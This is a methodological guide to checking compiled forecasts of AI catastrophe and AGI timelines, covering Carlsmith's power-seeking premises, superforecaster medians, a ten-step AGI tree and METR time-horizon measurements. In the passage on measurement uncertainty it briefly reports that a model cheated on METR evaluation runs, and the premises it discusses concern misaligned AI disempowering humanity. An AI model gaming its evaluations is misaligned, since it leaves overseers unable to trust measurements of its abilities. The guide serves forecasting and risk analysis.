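|---|---|
| The outcome | An existential catastrophe by 2070 in which all six of Carlsmith's premises come true |
| Who answered | Carlsmith and nine reviewers, between 2021 and 2023. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and everyone has equal weight. |
| The central estimate | A median of 4%, after multiplying each person's own answers |
| The spread | Eight of the ten are between 0.4% and 30%. The lowest is one in five million and the highest is 44%. |
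| A figure for decisions | A mean of 11%, for someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right |
| An important disagreement | The probability of disempowerment, given the earlier premises, ranges from 0.5% to 95%. |
| Another group's view | Superforecasters who reviewed the same argument had a median of 1% in May 2023. |
| What nobody knows | Nobody asked the ten how strong their evidence was. Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. |
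| What the figure omits | Catastrophes that happen when one of the premises is false, and deliberate misuse of AI |

The percentages are rounded because a difference between 4.3% and 4.4% would be meaningless here. If there is room for only one sentence, the compiler could write, "Ten people's estimates ranged from almost zero to 44%, with a median of 4%."

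## Checking a compiled forecast

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check a compiled forecast in an afternoon, but the order of the checks matters. A critic should start with where the numbers came from and what they mean, then redo the arithmetic, and only then vary the compiler's choices, such as the pooling rule. Testing how much the total depends on that rule is a waste of time if one of the entries answers a different question from the rest.

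Good Judgment's table is useful for practice because it contains two sets of group medians that don't seem to fit together. The September 2022 medians come from the 21 superforecasters who worked alone, and the May 2023 medians come from everyone who took part in the later rounds.

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
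| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six medians multiplied | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Median of the overall estimates | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Between the two dates, the product fell by about three quarters while the overall estimate more than tripled. Someone could use the same table to argue that superforecasters had become either less or more worried about AI.

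### Where the numbers came from and what they mean

The critic first traces each number to the question that people answered and copies the question's exact wording next to it. A forecast fails this check if it uses a number to mean something other than what the question asked. For example, one column in Good Judgment's spreadsheet has the heading "Extinction" and a May 2023 median of 6%, but the question also counts outcomes in which people survive and loss of control of AGI drastically curtails humanity's future. A compiler who relied on the heading would misreport the 6% as the chance of extinction alone.

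Summaries can introduce errors. According to an automatically generated summary on the forum where Carlsmith posted *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the superforecasters rated alignment difficulty lower than he did. A reader pointed out that their median was higher, at 58% compared with his 40%. Good Judgment's website gives the May 2023 figures, so anyone who quotes "the superforecasters' median" has to say which round they mean.

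The next step is to compare dates and definitions. Good Judgment also asked about AGI, and the median forecasts in May 2023 were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 6% estimate for catastrophe assumes that AGI exists by 2070 and covers the period up to 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1.0% overall estimate for Carlsmith's argument.

This gap isn't an error, because the 2.4% covers 130 more years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. But the 1.4-point difference can't be read as the risk after 2070. Some of the 1.0% could come from APS systems that fall short of AGI, and the 2.4% leaves those systems out.

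The two timelines figures are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 and only 40% to AGI. Carlsmith notes that the thresholds differ, so both can be right, but he isn't sure that the difference justifies such a large gap. If every AGI would also count as an APS system, the medians imply this chance of APS systems in a world without AGI:

(0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 67%

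That is a strong claim, and a critic should ask whether the forecasters would agree with it.

### Redoing the arithmetic

It takes a few minutes to multiply the premises' probabilities again and compare the product with people's direct estimates. If the two differ for no clear reason, someone may have made a mistake.

The individual answers for September 2022 are public, and eighteen forecasters gave a plain number for the overall probability. Multiplying each person's six answers and taking the median gives 0.20% for this group, compared with 0.89% from multiplying the medians of the premises. Most of the gap therefore arises because the median of the products generally differs from the product of the medians. The rest comes from Expert #4, whose overall estimate of 5% is above the group's median, although the product of that forecaster's six answers is far below it. This inconsistency raises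 the median from 0.20% to 0.25%, which the spreadsheet rounds to 0.3%.

The May 2023 gap is larger and goes the other way. The first five medians multiply to 0.52%, so the group appears to consider catastrophe, at 1.0%, about twice as likely as the disempowerment it requires. These answers would be incoherent from a single person, but they could come from a group whose members are each coherent. For example, if three people answer two questions with 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%, the medians multiply to 4%, but the median of their individual products is 20%.

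Some of the May forecasters may also have contradicted themselves, since several of the September forecasters gave overall estimates well above the products of their own probabilities for the premises. Without the individual answers from May, an outsider can't tell how much each cause contributes to the gap. A careful compiler would quote the 1.0% and add that the medians for the premises imply about 0.2%.

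### Changing one choice or leaving out one person

Once the entries and the arithmetic are sound, the critic can change one choice at a time and record the result. Here the starting point is the median of the eighteen plain overall estimates from September 2022:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| Include the three people who answered in words, using the low reading of each answer | 0.2% |
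| Replace each overall estimate with the product of that person's answers | 0.20% |
| Use only the ten AI experts | 0.15% |
| Use only the eight non-experts | 0.35% |
| Multiply the medians of the premises | 0.89% |
| Use the May 2023 median | 1.0% |
| Use the mean instead of the median | 2.6% |

The forecast fails if a change a reasonable person might make would reverse the conclusion. The claim that superforecasters put the risk below 1% holds under every change except the last two, and the claim that they put it below 5% holds under all of them.

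Testing changes one at a time can miss the effects of combining them. Replacing the overall estimates with products lowers the median by only 0.05 percentage points but lowers the mean from 2.6% to 1.6%. Two choices that each seem important are worth testing together.

Leaving out one forecaster at a time shows whether the result depends on any one of them. The September median stays between 0.2% and 0.3% whoever is left out, and the product of the premise medians stays between 0.66% and 1.1%. The mean ranges from 1.9% without Expert #9 to 2.8% without one of the lowest estimates. The mean for Carlsmith and his reviewers is slightly more sensitive, falling from 10.6% to 6.9% without Kokotajlo, whose six answers multiply to 44%.

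A forecast can stay stable when experts are left out one at a time and still be wrong, because this test can't reveal a bias they all share. The critic should also leave out whole groups of experts, especially groups recruited by a single organization.

### Stale entries

An entry is stale if the person who gave it would probably give a different answer today. To find stale entries, the critic can date every entry, list what has happened since, and check which nodes those events affect.

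Forecasts about AI can become outdated within weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In mid-January 2026, when the longest such horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, forecast that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The new measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra still thought the forecasts were too conservative.

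An old entry may still be usable. Setting an outdated node to 100% shows how much updating that node alone could raise the total. The superforecasters put the timelines node at 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase their overall estimate only from 1.0% to 1.25%. Wallace put it at 10%, so his overall estimate would rise from 2% to about 20%. His total therefore needs updating much more urgently, unless recent progress has also changed the superforecasters' views on what APS systems would do.

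### Auditing a ten-step tree

The same checks work on a tree with a very different subject. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The last column shows what the total would be if the step in that row were certain and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
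| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
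| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.44% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.44% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.42% |

The probabilities do multiply to 0.40%. No single step decides the result, since it would rise only to 2.5% even if cheap AGI were certain. Anyone who thinks the estimate is far too low has to reject several of the numbers or the structure of the forecast.

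The 0.4% forecast is for transformative AGI, which has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. One of the two authors later wrote that they would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as humans, or to AI that more than doubled the world economy. Comparing the 0.4% directly with Good Judgment's 12% for AGI by 2043 would therefore be misleading, because the two forecasts are for different questions.

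In a long online exchange with that author, one critic objected that several nodes were too vague to assign probabilities to. The critic asked whether the 60% for algorithms assumed unlimited computing power or a realistic amount, and the author replied that it assumed realistic amounts of time and computing power. The critic also thought that the $25 step, read literally, already implied most of the conclusion, and declined an invitation to fill in other numbers because the events weren't clear enough. This is a serious failure for a tree, because two people can't compare their probabilities for a step if they understand it differently.

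The critic's main objection was that the steps can substitute for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a smarter system can manage with worse robots. If five independent factors are each equally likely to turn out above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Requiring success at every step is like calculating the first probability when the second is the relevant one.

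The author replied that the framework uses conditional probabilities. That answers a complaint about treating the steps as independent, but not this one, because multiplying is correct only if failure at any step makes the final outcome impossible. Suppose there is a 30% chance of getting around a failure at any of the first five steps. Their probabilities become 72%, 58%, 41%, 72% and 62%, and the total rises from 0.4% to 2.9%. The last five steps already allow for this. The author explained that they give the chance that events such as wars don't delay AGI past 2043, not the chance that no such events happen.

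The critic also objected that those five steps correct the forecast for things that could slow AI down, but there is no similar list of things that could speed it up. The five corrections multiply to 38%, so they cut the total by more than half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have considered accelerating factors when they estimated the earlier steps, but a reader can't check that from the tree.

Both sides agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. The critic expected automated research to make the other steps much easier, while the author expected the physical world to remain a bottleneck. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go and score them instantly, but companies that train self-driving cars need real fleets and human supervisors. The author also thought existing robots were inadequate, because companies rarely hire people to operate them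 remotely even though plenty would do it for low wages.

### Which steps look different in late 2026

The evidence now at least partly favors the critic on research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the speedup may be twofold. If all AI research went twice as fast, the 16 years left before 2043 would contain as much progress as 32 years at the old pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. Faster research also doesn't speed up the construction of power stations by the same amount.

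The algorithms step also looks more likely than 60%. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. However, the definition requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

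The case for raising the 40% estimate for fast learning is weaker. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is the bottleneck the author described with self-driving cars, so a mathematical proof is little evidence that AI has overcome it.

The probabilities of some steps change as time passes. The 70% for avoiding a derailing war covered about 19.5 years, and 3.5 of them have passed without one. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of avoiding such a war for the remaining 16 years is 0.7^(16/19.5), or about 75%.

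Suppose a critic gives 90% to algorithms, 60% to fast learning and 75% to avoiding a derailing war, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The total rises to 0.96%, still below 1%. If the critic also raises the cost step from 16% to 50%, the total becomes 3.0%. The headline claim therefore depends heavily on what AGI would cost to run, and on whether the steps are as necessary as the multiplication assumes.

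### Scoring a tree as its questions resolve

A compiled forecast can also be checked against events. Log loss is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It suits trees because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities at its nodes, so the loss for the path is the sum of the losses at those nodes. The critic can therefore score each node as it resolves, before the final outcome is known.

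For example, Wallace and the anonymous engineer gave the same overall probability of 2%, so nobody could tell from the final outcome which of them was more accurate. Their scores on individual nodes can still differ. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Wallace's log loss on that node will be −ln(0.10) = 2.30 and the engineer's will be −ln(0.90) = 0.11. A node whose conditions never come true should get no score, because if nobody can build APS systems, nobody can grade the answers about how such systems would behave.

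To score a node, the critic must first decide whether the event has happened, which can be difficult. In 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median probabilities for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

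On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step the next day, using several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

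AI has solved two Millennium Prize problems, but the LEAP question remains open. For this question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one problem that people had solved before, the Poincaré conjecture, the institute recognized the proof seven years after publication. The Riemann proof may be hard to publish in a qualifying outlet. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

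The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no" because a solution had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland found this rule and put the probability at 2%, which will earn him an excellent score. That score won't be evidence that he correctly expected slow progress in mathematics.

A similar question from Metaculus (2024) has different pitfalls, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, so even a published version might not count. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. A compiler who had entered any of these forecasts in a tree as the chance that AI would become able to solve such problems would have understated what the forecasters expected of AI.

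### When the measuring stick moves

The LEAP panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. This is the same measure as Cotra's, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only people who answered after that could have known the record had doubled, so a compiler should separate the answers by date if the data allow it.

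These medians look too low, since the record was close to them with more than seven months to go. But the measurement itself is uncertain enough to affect the score:

- METR doesn't test every leading model, and warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using.
- In January, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The November update added much longer tasks, so the critic needs to know which version applies.
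- METR (2026) couldn't settle on a simple result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.
- A March analysis by METR (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks affected the 80% horizons more than the 50% ones, and lowered them for most recent models.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would turn 3.1 hours into anything from 1.3 to 7.1.

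The rate of growth is more reliable. In ErnestScribbler's tests, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A benchmark question can also resolve correctly but provide little evidence about the event that a tree needs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 with data from real work inside AI companies. The extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours isn't a METR measurement, and the internal tasks are a different mixture from the benchmark's.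 But a compiler who used METR's benchmark to represent useful work would still need a separate probability that benchmark results carry over to that work.

### Why one result is a weak test

If the Clay Institute recognizes an AI-assisted solution by 2030, Mayland's 40% will score better than the experts' 20.4%, with a log loss of 0.92 compared with 1.59. For someone who had considered both forecasts equally credible, Bayes' rule then gives odds of 40 to 20.4 in Mayland's favor, which is only a 66% chance that his was the better forecast. If the institute doesn't recognize one in time, the odds become 60 to 79.6, and that chance is 43%. Raising it above 95% would take five independent results as favorable to Mayland as recognition of a solution.

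Events given a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so when one happens, it is only weak evidence against the forecast. The time-horizon medians are even weaker evidence, because half of all results should be above a well-calibrated forecaster's medians. To judge whether a result was surprising, the critic needs the rest of each person's distribution, such as the 90th percentile.

Several good results may still add little evidence, because the questions that resolve first are mostly about capabilities and, like the seed questions, tend to share a cause. Carlsmith's fifth premise, disempowerment, can't resolve unless misaligned systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage.

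### Updating the questions that remain

When a node resolves in the direction of the final outcome, its probability becomes 100%, and each person's total rises in proportion. The later answers don't have to change, because people gave them on the assumption that this step would happen.

Updating the pooled estimate after an event takes more care, because people who gave the event a higher probability should gain weight. If the pooled estimate is the mean of whole trees, the simplest method is to divide the pooled total by the pooled probability of the event. The ten complete sets of answers on Carlsmith's argument have a mean total of 10.6% and a mean timelines answer of 62.2%, so the arrival of APS systems would raise their combined estimate to 17%.

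Partial news is harder to use if an answer combines several events. Two panelists might each have given 20% to the Millennium Prize question for 2030. One thought there was a 25% chance that AI would solve a problem in time and an 80% chance that the Clay Institute would then recognize the solution by the deadline. The other put these chances at 50% and 40%. Now that the proofs exist, the first panelist should say 80% and the second 40%. Their original answers were identical, so a compiler can't make this update without knowing their reasons. Asking the panelists about each event separately would have avoided this problem.

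News can be relevant to a forecast without resolving any of its nodes. Carlsmith's argument doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof by AI would be evidence about timelines. Suppose a forecaster had put 65% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, and thinks such a proof by 2026 was three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The proof raises the odds from 65:35 to 195:35, which is a probability of 85%. If nothing else changes, a total of 5.1% becomes 6.7%.

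The later premises may need to change too. If powerful systems arrive sooner, researchers have less time to make them safe. A correct proof that no person can read might make someone more pessimistic about checking advanced AI's work, or more optimistic, since a computer could verify the proof. The compiler should ask about each remaining node separately instead of assuming that one piece of news moves them all the same way.

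### Checklist

| Check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Trace each number to the question and the person | The only source is a heading or a summary, or two entries turn out to be the same estimate |
| Compare dates, conditions and definitions | One entry ends in 2070 and another in 2200, or AGI stands in for APS systems without a bridging probability |
| Ask what a "no" at each step would mean | The outcome could still happen, but the tree counts that branch as zero |
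| Redo the multiplication, for each person and for the group | The totals differ, and medians, rounding or omitted branches don't explain it |
| Compare the products with direct estimates | The compiler used the lower or higher one without giving a reason |
| Change one choice at a time, then the important ones together | A reasonable change reverses the conclusion |
| Leave out each person, then each group | One forecaster or one recruiter determines the answer |
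| Date every entry, and set stale nodes to 100% | Old answers hold the total far below what it would be if those nodes had come true |
| Read the resolution rules before scoring | The literal answer is "no" although the event that the tree needs has happened |
| Score the nodes that have resolved | The compiler treats one success, or several with the same cause, as a long record |
| Update the remaining nodes one by one | A surprise about capabilities has changed every probability in the tree, or only the total |
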